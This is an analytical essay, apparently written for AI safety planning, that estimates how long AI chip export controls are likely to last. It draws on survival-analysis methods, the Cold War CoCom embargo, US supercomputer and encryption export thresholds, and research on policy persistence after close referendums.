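# How often technology controls are reversed, and what that means for AI safety planning

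## What counts as a reversal, and how a base rate is built

A technology control is any government restriction on making, using, selling or exporting a technology. Governments have controlled machine tools, satellites, computers and other technologies, and later lifted or relaxed many of those controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and some AI safety plans assume that such restrictions will continue. A plan that needs chip restrictions for five years can't be more likely to work than the restrictions are to last that long. For example, if a plan has a 90 percent chance of working with the restrictions in place and no chance without them, and the restrictions have a 50 percent chance of lasting five years, the plan's overall chance of working is 45 percent.

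An estimate of how long a control will last usually starts from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. To build one, an analyst must decide what counts as the end of a control, which past controls are comparable, and how to treat controls that are still in force. Reasonable analysts make these choices differently and can reach very different estimates.

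### Why governments aim at computing power

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring or restricting the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. A chip is a physical object that its holder can disconnect, and while one developer is using its capacity, nobody else can. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, housed in data centres that use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023.

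The chips also come from only a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, which most AI developers use. A government that can influence two or three companies can therefore influence who gets advanced chips.

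Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in compute controls. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and running one copy of a trained model takes far less compute than training it. Restrictions also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. Most of these problems grow with time, so a control can become less effective well before anyone repeals it.

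### How an export control works

An export control is a rule against sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian goods that also have military uses.

The list needs a definition of the goods, and for chips that means a performance threshold. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) explains that the October 2022 rule set thresholds of 600 gigabytes per second for moving data on and off the chip and 4,800 trillion operations per second for calculation. These matched Nvidia's A100 chip almost exactly. Chip designers can use published thresholds to work out what they may still sell, and Nvidia then released a weaker version of the A100, the A800, for the Chinese market.

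A control also needs a list of destinations, and often some exceptions. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a US framework of January 2025, since rescinded, sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential access. Where no exception applies, exporters need a licence, and their chances of getting one depend heavily on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits.

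*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule BIS issued in January, moved one class of chips from denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The class includes Nvidia's H200 and has its own thresholds for processing performance and memory bandwidth. Applicants must certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received, that an independent US laboratory will test the chips before export, and that the buyer will screen remote users. BIS issued the final rule without prior public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows.

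Enforcement is the hardest part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what the chip controls assume officials can do: check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a shipment passes through a third country, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power over the internet or combining many weaker chips. The controls provide none of these abilities. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, judged that the H200 conditions would be hard to audit once the chips were in China.

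### Reversal, loosening and hollowing out

A control has many parts, so it can fail in several ways. Suppose a country forbids exporting industrial lasers above 100 watts to a rival.

A reversal is the formal end of a control by repeal, revocation, lifting, or expiry without a replacement. In the laser case, the order is in its fourth year when a new government revokes it, and exporters no longer need a licence.

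A loosening leaves a control in place but lets substantially more through. Here the ministry keeps the order but raises the limit to 500 watts, so most lasers on the market now pass.

Hollowing out means a control formally remains in force but stops having its intended effect. The 100-watt limit never changes, but the rival buys the lasers through a trading company in a third country until its own factories can make equally powerful ones.

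Political scientists study a closely related process called policy drift. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2019) describes how a policy's effects can change because nobody updates its rules as circumstances change. For example, a minimum wage loses value to inflation if it isn't raised. Opponents of a policy often prefer drift to repeal, since they need only block an update and the public seldom notices.

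A change counts as a loosening if it lets through more of what the government set out to stop. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators revisit the list of controlled technologies from time to time, and a higher threshold may only keep the list up to date. If ordinary lasers become five times as powerful, a limit five times as high may stop the same share of the market as before. The H200 rule counts as a loosening because it reopened a route that had been nearly closed, even though the licence requirement stayed in place.

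The base rate also depends on whether one counts single rules or the whole system around them. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that when the US government rescinded the January 2025 framework, the legal authority beneath it stayed intact. The rescission is therefore a reversal after a few months if one counts rules, but not a reversal if one counts the export-control system as a whole.

The ten invented controls below show how much the definition can matter.

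| Control | Years in force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Revoked |
| B | 2 | Revoked |
| C | 2 | Expired, not replaced |
| D | 3 | Repealed |
| E | 6 | Lifted |
| F | 7 | Revoked |
| G | 4 so far | Still running, unchanged |
| H | 8 so far | Still running, loosened after 2 years |
| I | 12 so far | Still running, loosened after 5 years |
| J | 15 so far | Still running, hollowed out after 6 years |

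Six of the ten ended in a reversal. Including loosenings raises the count to eight, and including hollowing out as well raises it to nine. The same history therefore gives a base rate of 60, 80 or 90 percent, so a figure means little unless its author says which events it covers.

A plan that depends on a rival being short of chips should use the widest count of reversals, because the rival gains from a loosening or a failure of enforcement much as it does from a repeal. The widest count is also the hardest to make. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, advises choosing an endpoint that nobody can misclassify, which is why death from any cause is a more reliable measure than death from one disease. Unlike a repeal, hollowing out has no date or document, so two careful analysts may disagree by years on when it happened, or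 on whether it happened.

### Choosing the comparison

A reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable to the one being forecast. The US chip controls belong to several: export controls on computers, economic measures against a rival state, rules that an agency can rewrite, and restrictions on dangerous technology. Measures in these classes have been reversed at different rates.

Reversals have been counted most systematically for economic sanctions. By 2018, governments had lifted around 85 percent of 292 sanctions cases since 1990, according to *Easier In Than Out*. That rate may overstate the risk to plans that depend on lasting technology controls, because sanctions usually come with a demand, and governments have a reason to lift them if the target gives in. A chip control meant to keep a rival behind has no equivalent end point. It is unclear how much this difference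 matters, because fewer than half of the sanctions ended with even partial compliance.

The base rate also depends on what counts as one case. *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2022) records a separate case for each government or body that imposes restrictions on the same target. If the United States and the European Union both sanction a country and later lift their sanctions, the dataset counts two endings where a historian might see one episode.

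No reference class avoids these difficulties. A narrow class, such as export controls on advanced chips, has too few cases to give a stable rate, while a broad class has plenty of cases but most of them are unlike the one in question. The usual remedy is to compute the rate for several classes and see how much the results differ.

### Censoring and the hazard rate

Even with the definition and the class settled, "60 percent ended" is a poor guide to a five-year plan because it doesn't show when the controls ended. Similarly, Clark and colleagues call the relapse rates in a lung cancer trial, 81 percent in one group and 69 percent in the other, potentially misleading because they don't account for how long patients stayed well before relapsing.

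Averaging the lifetimes of only the controls that were reversed gives a figure that is much too low. For A to F, that average is (1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 7) ÷ 6, or 3.5 years. It leaves out the four controls still in force, G to J, three of which have already outlasted all the others. Averaging all ten as if those four had ended today gives 6 years, which is still too low because they have not ended. Not knowing a case's full duration because it was still running when the data ended is called censoring.

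The remedy is to count the time during which each control could have ended. The six reversed controls contribute 21 years and the four survivors contribute 39, or 60 "control-years" in total. The hazard rate is the chance that a control still in force ends within the next period, usually a year. Six endings in 60 control-years give a hazard rate of about 10 percent a year. Engineers use the inverse of this calculation. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), they customarily estimate the mean time between failures by dividing total time on test by the number of failures. For the ten controls, this gives 10 years, nearly three times the naive average.

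If the chance of reversal is 10 percent a year, a control has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of lasting five years. A strategist who relied on the naive average of 3.5 years would infer a 29 percent annual chance of reversal and a 19 percent chance of lasting five years, and might abandon a plan with better-than-even odds.

These figures also depend on the definition of failure. The next table repeats the calculation for each count, including time only up to the first qualifying event and assuming that none of A to F weakened before it ended.

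| What counts as failure | Failures | Control-years | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 6 | 60 | 10% | 59% |
| Reversal or loosening | 8 | 47 | 17% | 39% |
| Reversal, loosening or hollowing out | 9 | 38 | 24% | 26% |

These calculations assume a constant hazard, but the hazard often changes over time. Four of the six reversals came within three years of adoption, when the hazard was about 15 percent a year (4 endings in 26 control-years). Afterwards it was about 6 percent (2 in 34). At that later rate, a control that has lasted three years would have roughly a 74 percent chance of lasting five more. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether the forecast period starts at adoption or today. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Clark and colleagues explain, avoids assuming a constant rate. It multiplies together the shares of remaining controls that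 survive each time one ends. For the toy set it gives 9/10 × 7/9 × 6/7, or 60 percent at five years, close to the simpler estimate.

Six endings are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 95 percent interval around the rate of 10 percent runs from about 4 to 22 percent a year, which puts the chance of a control ending within five years between roughly 20 and 70 percent. Real datasets of technology controls are often not much larger.

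These methods also require censoring to be unrelated to when a control would otherwise have been reversed. Suppose a ministry folds an old control into a stricter one, and the analyst treats the old control as censored at that date. Ministries tend to fold in controls they want to keep, so the censored controls would have lasted longer than average, and the estimated hazard comes out too high.

### Which cases reach the list

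Even a correct formula gives a misleading base rate if the list of cases is lopsided. Famous reversals are easy to remember, while people have little reason to write about a control that stays in force for thirty years without incident. Maas (2022), in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, argues that people remember failures of arms control and overlook technologies that were never built, so they underestimate how often restraint has worked.

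Lists that try to correct for this have the opposite slant. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need investigation. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone passed up a valuable technology out of concern for others, and finds them by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. Such lists are good evidence that restraint can happen, but they cannot show how often, since nobody was collecting the failures alongside. The critics' lists have the same defect. James Lewis's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes a series of US export controls that backfired and covers the successes in a single sentence.

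Looking only at the controls in force today creates a different problem. In the toy set, this would leave only G to J, which have an average age of almost ten years and no reversals. It is safest to choose the list of controls before looking at their outcomes, for example by taking every control that one agency adopted in a given decade and tracking what happened to each.

Even with careful counting, there are three competing views of what the record shows. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Lind and Mastanduno conclude from the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc that technology controls will probably weaken over time. A second view is that adopted policies usually last, because public attention moves on and few politicians gain by reopening the question. A third is that how long a control lasts depends on bargaining, and so on what the other side can offer or threaten.

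## The view that technology controls wear away: the Cold War embargo, supercomputers and encryption

James A. Lewis has made perhaps the bluntest case that technology controls wear away. He helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, a loose international agreement through which about forty governments now coordinate their export controls. In *The End of Export Controls*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he calls export controls "a relic" and argues that controls on goods with both civilian and military uses often backfire.

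On this view, when a government stops its companies from selling a useful product to a rival, the rival finds another supplier or builds its own, which is easier today than in the Cold War because research and supply chains cross more borders. The new suppliers then compete for customers in other countries, and the original exporters lose market share, often permanently. Eventually the government drops the control because it is hurting domestic industry, or keeps it even though the rival no longer needs the original exporters.

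The examples in Lewis's CEPA article include drones and machine tools. The United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, and Turkey developed the Bayraktar, which is cheaper and quicker to build than US models. In the 1980s, a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union machine tools that made its submarines quieter. US officials responded with tight controls on American toolmakers, and most of those companies went out of business. Lewis doesn't estimate how many would have failed anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the controls caused.

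Lewis does support some controls. The CSIS essay backs bans on arms sales to China and restrictions on chipmaking machines, which Lewis credits with setting China back years. The CEPA article counts jet-engine components as a success because the controls covered the know-how as well as the product. The argument that controls wear away is therefore strongest for finished goods that companies make in large numbers.

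William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export administration, accepts much of this. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, Reinsch lists supercomputers, encryption and night-vision equipment among the products for which strict US controls encouraged foreign substitutes. But Reinsch thinks loose controls also fail, because exported goods reach rivals by some route, and a rival that is close behind gains more from them.

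US law already allows for part of Lewis's argument through the idea of foreign availability. Under the Export Administration Act, a product counts as available abroad if the controlled country can get it without restriction from outside the United States, in large enough quantities and of good enough quality to make the control ineffective. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) argued that foreign suppliers were only part of the problem. Officials can control a product effectively only if few companies sell it, few customers use it and each unit is easy to trace, and personal computers met none of these conditions.

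The National Academies panel also judged that the West had, on average, been unable to keep a technological lead of more than eight years over the Soviet Union. It suggested taking products off the control list eight years after they first went on sale, or raising thresholds as technology improved. A rising threshold may only keep pace with technology, so it doesn't by itself support Lewis's view. A better test is to count a change as a retreat if it released a product that the rival couldn't already get and that still had military value, and as an adjustment otherwise.

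### The Cold War embargo

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, ran the Western embargo on strategic goods for the Soviet bloc and China. It began work in January 1950 with seven members and eventually had seventeen, made up of most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. No treaty bound them. Their representatives met in Paris and agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, which each government enforced under its own laws. Members argued little about arms and nuclear materials and mostly disputed the industrial list, which covered goods such as computers, jet engines and machine tools.

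CoCom kept its lists secret, but the researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated their length from published national lists and private interviews. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, printed the estimates in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979).

| Date of list | Items under embargo | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | First list |
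| November 1951 | 270 | 184 more |
| January 1952 | 285 | 15 more |
| March 1954 | 265 | 20 fewer |
| August 1954 | 170 | 95 fewer |
| March 1958 | 181 | 11 more |
| July 1958 | 118 | 63 fewer |
| August 1965 | 161 | 43 more |
| September 1969 | 156 | 5 fewer |
| September 1972 | 151 | 5 fewer |
| March 1976 | 149 | 2 fewer |

The largest changes in the length of the embargo list followed wars and diplomacy more closely than the spread of technology. The list more than tripled around the Korean War, fell by over a third within five months in 1954, after the fighting had ended, and fell by another third in 1958. It then grew again and barely changed for a decade. The list would have shrunk steadily if the embargo had worn away steadily, but it was still longer in 1976 than in 1949.

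Item counts are a crude measure, though. One entry can cover a single product or a whole class, and according to a US government statement of 1978, most changes only modernised the technical descriptions. CoCom could therefore allow many more exports without deleting any entries.

It could also grant exceptions, which let a company make one sale of a listed product. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. US prices rose by only about 80 percent in that decade, so most of the increase was real. The number of approvals rose from 1,243 in 1974 to 1,646 in 1975, fell to 884 in 1976 and 836 in 1977, then rose to 1,035 in 1978. Members rarely refused a request. In 1977 they rejected 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. Yet the United States, which wanted the strictest embargo, also submitted around half of the requests. Its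 companies led the world in computers, which made up 63 percent of the value of approved exceptions that year.

The exceptions loosened the controls, but only modestly. Their total value in 1977 was a fifth of the $1.1 billion of goods that Western Europe alone had exported to Eastern Europe in 1955.

Theft and smuggling probably did more damage. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how, by the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to obtain foreign technology, bribing customs officials and setting up dummy companies. Some Western companies also sold willingly. Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary turned down Soviet buyers until it learned that French companies were selling them similar equipment. The US Defense Department calculated that the Soviet effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

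It is unclear how much the embargo slowed the Soviet military, and *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by the American Foreign Service Association, notes that there is little hard evidence either way. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a US lead of two to five years. But the same article quotes the CIA economist James Noren, who wrote that the agency was "consistently bearish" about the controls, partly because the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

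The Soviet economy could also explain the gap. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all competing for the same IBM computer. A country that used smuggled computers so badly might have lagged even without an embargo.

CoCom's final decline began in 1990. In June its members agreed to delete 30 items and to replace the whole industrial list with a shorter "core list" of essential goods, the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). According to a White House statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991), the June cut was 33 percent and the core list would halve what remained. Together these steps left about a third of the original controls and lifted those on most of the computers the United States was then exporting.

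The White House gave two reasons: the strategic situation was changing, and some technologies had spread so quickly that the old lists were obsolete. Lewis's view explains only the second reason. The Warsaw Pact was already disintegrating, and CoCom was easing its rules for Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, which had agreed to prevent Western technology from reaching the Soviet Union. CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, names no target countries, and its members cannot veto one another's exports.

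The obvious reply to Lewis is that CoCom lasted 45 years, which is a long time. It ran under ten US presidents and outlasted every government that founded it, as well as France's Fourth Republic, the dictatorships in Portugal and Greece, and the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", although they later call its results mixed. The Office of Technology Assessment remarked on its "surprising longevity" as early as 1979, when German, French and Japanese officials were criticising its rules but still wanted the organisation to continue. They also said they would restrict military technology even without it.

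CoCom's history is strong evidence that an embargo can outlive its founders while its members share an enemy, but weaker evidence that any particular restriction will last. CoCom lasted over four decades if only reversals count, but less than five years if loosenings count too, because it cut back its controls in August 1954.

### Supercomputers

A list of controlled items doesn't show changes within an item, such as a higher speed limit for computers. Such changes can be traced in US supercomputer controls because they depended on a single number, a computer's rating in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated this from the machine's design, without running a program. One Intel Itanium processor was rated at about 6,500 MTOPS, and a server with 32 of them at about 190,000. The rating left out how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it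 between processors, which can matter more for real performance.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the thresholds above which exporters needed a licence. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers by risk, and tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date announced | Threshold in MTOPS | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General definition of a supercomputer |
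| 1994 | 1,500 | General definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilians | Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3, all users |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3, all users |

The table has seven increases after 1992. This matches *Export Controls* (2002), which counts seven presidential revisions between 1993 and January 2002. The report is by GAO, Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office.

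The threshold rose from 195 to 190,000 in ten years, doubling about once a year, though its scope changed along the way. For civilian buyers in tier 3 alone, the limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000 in six years, an average of one doubling every 15 months. It stayed at 7,000 for the first four years, until February 2000, and the whole 27-fold rise took effect over the next 25 months.

The fastest supercomputers were improving at a similar pace. The speed of the top machine in the TOP500 ranking doubled about every 12 to 15 months between 1993 and 2002. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktops in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 threshold. If the government had kept that threshold, exporters would have needed a licence to send ordinary office computers to China. Some increase in the threshold was therefore unavoidable, though not every increase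 was necessarily justified.

The case for the 1996 increase came largely from a 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The researchers judged whether officials could control a type of computer by six features: its power, its size, its price, how easily a user could upgrade it, how many units companies sold, and whether they sold through dealers. They argued that control became impossible about two years after a model went on open sale, since its maker might no longer know where the older machines had gone. By this reasoning, computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control, and those of 7,000 would be by 1997. They also argued that lower limits would burden the industry and make export controls as a whole less credible.

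GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study had no data to support these conclusions. The researchers had not estimated the cost of enforcement, and their estimate of how many units were too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. They had also not assessed what China or Russia could do with the computers, although they had been asked to.

GAO then found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide, but Japan had similar export controls, and two of the three reported no sales to tier 3 countries. China's own machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS using US technology. According to one US official, Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

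The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and that worldwide availability mattered more. GAO counted only what a buyer could get from outside the United States, while Commerce and the Stanford researchers also counted US computers so common that any determined buyer could get some despite the controls. Lewis's claim about foreign competitors depends on GAO's definition, and under that definition the 1996 increase came before there were foreign competitors.

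The increase cut the number of supercomputer export licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters sent 77 of the machines to China without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997. GAO also reported the illegal sale of 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

By 2000 the argument for higher thresholds was stronger. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS, well above the licence threshold of 28,000. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. An Indian facility that the US government had listed as a proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster design. But clusters were harder to run than ready-made supercomputers, because users had to do by hand much of the work that a manufacturer's software would automate.

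The January 2002 increase had much less support. A 1998 defence act required the president to justify such changes to Congress, and the administration named ten companies that it said would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers, rated near 190,000 MTOPS, by early 2002. When GAO contacted the ten companies, only one, Unisys, was making them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and Commerce had not done a formal study to check it. The State Department defended the increase by arguing that clustering had made powerful computers impossible to control, although the Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster could not match a single machine.

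There was also little sign that US companies were losing sales. In 2001 they applied for only 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and Commerce approved 15 of them. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India that year. Other Wassenaar members kept their threshold at 28,000 MTOPS, so US exporters now had looser rules than their competitors.

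The supercomputer record therefore supports Lewis on the direction of change but only partly on its cause. Technology did spread, mainly through cheap components that anyone could link together. But when the government made its largest concessions, there was little evidence of foreign substitutes or lost markets. The industry lobbied officials over future sales it feared losing, and that fear seems to have mattered more than actual losses.

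The control also survived. In December 2005 Wassenaar members agreed to replace MTOPS with "weighted teraflops", a measure that counts high-precision calculations.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many. As computers get faster, they can search through longer keys, so encryption with a fixed limit on key length protects its users less and less.

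In the early 1990s, US export rules treated most strong encryption as a weapon. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list by executive order, a change he reported to Congress in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (1996). Companies could then export products of any key length after a single review if the products allowed key recovery, a way for an authorised third party to obtain the key. Companies that promised to develop such products could also export 56-bit encryption without key recovery until January 1999.

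Under the 1996 policy, the government gave up its limit on encryption strength in return for a way to keep reading messages. Officials expected the remaining controls to work because few countries could produce highly sophisticated encryption, and most of those that could shared US security concerns.

New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes a sustained campaign against the controls by technology companies, privacy advocates and technical experts from across the political spectrum. Others sued, arguing that licensing the export of encryption code restricted free speech. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, courts in California and Ohio held that the First Amendment protects source code and let the challenges proceed, while courts that saw the code mainly as a working tool were less sympathetic. Five congressional committees worked on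 a bill to loosen the controls and produced partly contradictory versions.

The administration gave way before Congress passed a law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, it announced in September 1999 that companies could export encryption with keys of any length, with some exceptions. They would not have to provide key recovery and would file fewer reports with the government. The rules followed in January 2000, and Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that the industry regarded them as a victory. In October 2000 the government further loosened controls on exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

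Some controls remained. Grimmett's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) explains that in January 2001 the State Department still applied stricter rules to encryption it classed as a defence product, and Commerce still required licences for certain other hardware and software. But the government did not bring back the old system even after the terrorist attacks of 2001, as Diffie and Landau noted in the title of a later article, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

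Encryption is Lewis's best case, because the government gave up its main aim. It could have kept the rules up to date by raising the key limit a few bits every few years. Instead it removed the limit for most products and dropped key recovery too. However, the episode fits poorly with a less familiar part of Lewis's argument. Lewis says that foreign software companies were displacing American ones until the controls ended, and that American companies then became dominant, so the loss was not permanent in that market, at least.

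Encryption may also be a poor guide to controls on physical goods such as chips, which a government might stop at a port. Anyone with a copy of encryption software can send it abroad in seconds, and in 1991 the National Academies panel had already classed widely available software as uncontrollable.

### Retreats and adjustments

The test gives mixed results for the main changes. The classifications below are judgements based on the evidence above, and some are close calls.

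| Change | Could the target already get the goods? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom list cut, 1954 | No clear evidence that it could | Probably a retreat, after the Korean War |
| CoCom core list, 1991 | In part | Both |
| Computer threshold of 7,000 for civilians, 1996 | Not readily from foreign suppliers | Mostly a retreat |
| Computer threshold of 28,000, 2000 | Largely, through clusters | Mostly an adjustment |
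| Computer threshold of 190,000, 2002 | Not readily, since only one of the ten named companies made such a server | Retreat |
| End of most key-length limits, 2000 | In part, from foreign software companies | Retreat |

The classification of the 1996 entry depends on the dispute between GAO and the Commerce Department. Someone who thinks US computers had already become too common to track would call that year's increase in the control threshold an adjustment. The 2002 increase would be harder to defend on those grounds, because hardly anyone had yet made the computers it released from control.

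Even a true adjustment, in which the threshold rises with the frontier, can let a rival buy faster computers than before. The rival may stay behind, but military tasks don't become harder just because computers get faster. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, which was slower than any ordinary desktop of 2004. A US Energy Department agency concluded in 2001 that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. Within a year, China could buy computers rated at 190,000 MTOPS without a licence. By then, according to Defense Department figures that GAO cited, computers up to that rating could meet 98 percent of the US military's own computing needs.

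AI chip controls involve the same choice between preserving a lead and denying a capability. If a threshold doubled every year, as the supercomputer limit did on average, it would be 32 times as high after five years. A safety plan that depends on a rival staying some distance behind might still work, provided the frontier advanced at least as fast. A plan that depends on the rival staying below a fixed amount of computing power would fail, even though the control was still in force and officials had only kept it up to date.

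## The view that adopted policies usually last: evidence from referendums, statutes and executive orders

The embargo on the Soviet bloc, the supercomputer limits and the encryption rules are well known partly because people fought over them. Researchers who have studied hundreds or thousands of more ordinary policies mostly find that governments leave them unchanged.

According to this second view, adopted policies usually last because repealing them takes work. Someone has to draft the change, persuade the officials or legislators who must approve it, and defend it in public. Politicians will do that when voters or donors are angry about a policy. But attention usually moves on after adoption, and a policy that nobody is thinking about can stay in force even if most people would now vote against it. The same inertia keeps rejected policies from being adopted later, so one narrow vote can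 settle a question for generations.

### Close referendums

The best evidence for this view comes from *Persistence in policy* (2023) by Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford University. Freitas-Groff traced what happened to more than 800 US state policies that voters had narrowly passed or narrowly rejected since 1900.

Freitas-Groff used only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50 percent. Comparing all the policies that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because the ones that passed were more popular and would probably have done better anyway. A measure that gets 50.5 percent is probably about as popular as one that gets 49.5 percent, and rain on polling day might have swapped their results. Only one becomes law, so any large difference between the two groups decades later should be due to the vote itself. In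 this method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, the researcher plots the share of policies in place after a given period, such as forty years, against the original vote, fits a line on each side of the threshold, and measures the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers. The gap had shrunk from 100 percentage points to about 40, mostly because some losers passed later, usually within the first few years or decades. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz found the same pattern in local votes on land conservation, where supporters of a narrowly defeated measure often tried again and won.

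The gap shows how much winning changes, so it is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to campaign for a policy. The 80 percent figure is more relevant to a plan that relies on a policy already in force. If the risk of losing a policy were constant and 80 percent were still in place after a century, that risk would be only about 0.2 percent a year. If all the losses had come in the first twenty years, the risk in those years would have been about 1 percent a year. The true rate of repeal is probably somewhat higher, since a policy that a state repealed and later readopted would still count as in place.

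The gap also closed more slowly as time passed. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of a vote has a half-life of about 50 years. If the effect had kept shrinking at that pace, the gap would have been 25 points after 100 years and 6 after 200. It was still about 40 points after 100 years, so the hazard rate must have fallen, and a forecast based on the early decades would have underestimated how long the effect lasts. Freitas-Groff calculates that a narrow win keeps a policy in place for at least 100 extra years on average, whereas charities that fund policy campaigns had typically assumed about five.

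### Why attention matters

Freitas-Groff argues that the hazard falls because interest in a subject is unusually high when a referendum takes place and then returns to normal, leaving few people who care enough to organise another vote. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters had changed their minds about the policies or that the policies had built up their own support.

The rate at which surviving policies are reversed can also fall over time because the fragile ones go first, even if no single policy becomes more secure. But this sorting alone wouldn't explain why attention predicts which policies last. Policies were modestly less likely to persist if they had received more news coverage before the election season or directly affected more people.

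Freitas-Groff's other exception is policies that governments can adjust by degree, such as taxes. When Congress or voters reject one of these, a weaker version often passes later, so the original vote matters less in the long run.

Controls on AI chips have both features. Large companies lose sales because of them, and the rivalry between the United States and China keeps them in the news. They also can't easily fade from view, because a fixed threshold covers more ordinary products each year, as it did with supercomputers. The makers of those products then have a reason to ask officials to reopen the rule. Officials can adjust speed thresholds, country lists, volume caps and the standard for reviewing licences. The US government loosened its supercomputer and encryption controls, which had the same two features.

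It is unclear how much this should lower the estimate for chip controls. Attention attracts people who want stricter rules as well as people who want looser ones, so a reopened rule may end up stricter. The evidence on adjustable policies is mostly about proposals that failed. It suggests that some chip restriction would probably have been adopted even without the October 2022 rule, but it is only indirect evidence that an adopted rule moves towards a compromise. Freitas-Groff's data have too few cases in any one policy area to show whether that area is different. Foreign governments also rarely try to defeat state ballot measures.

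### Executive orders

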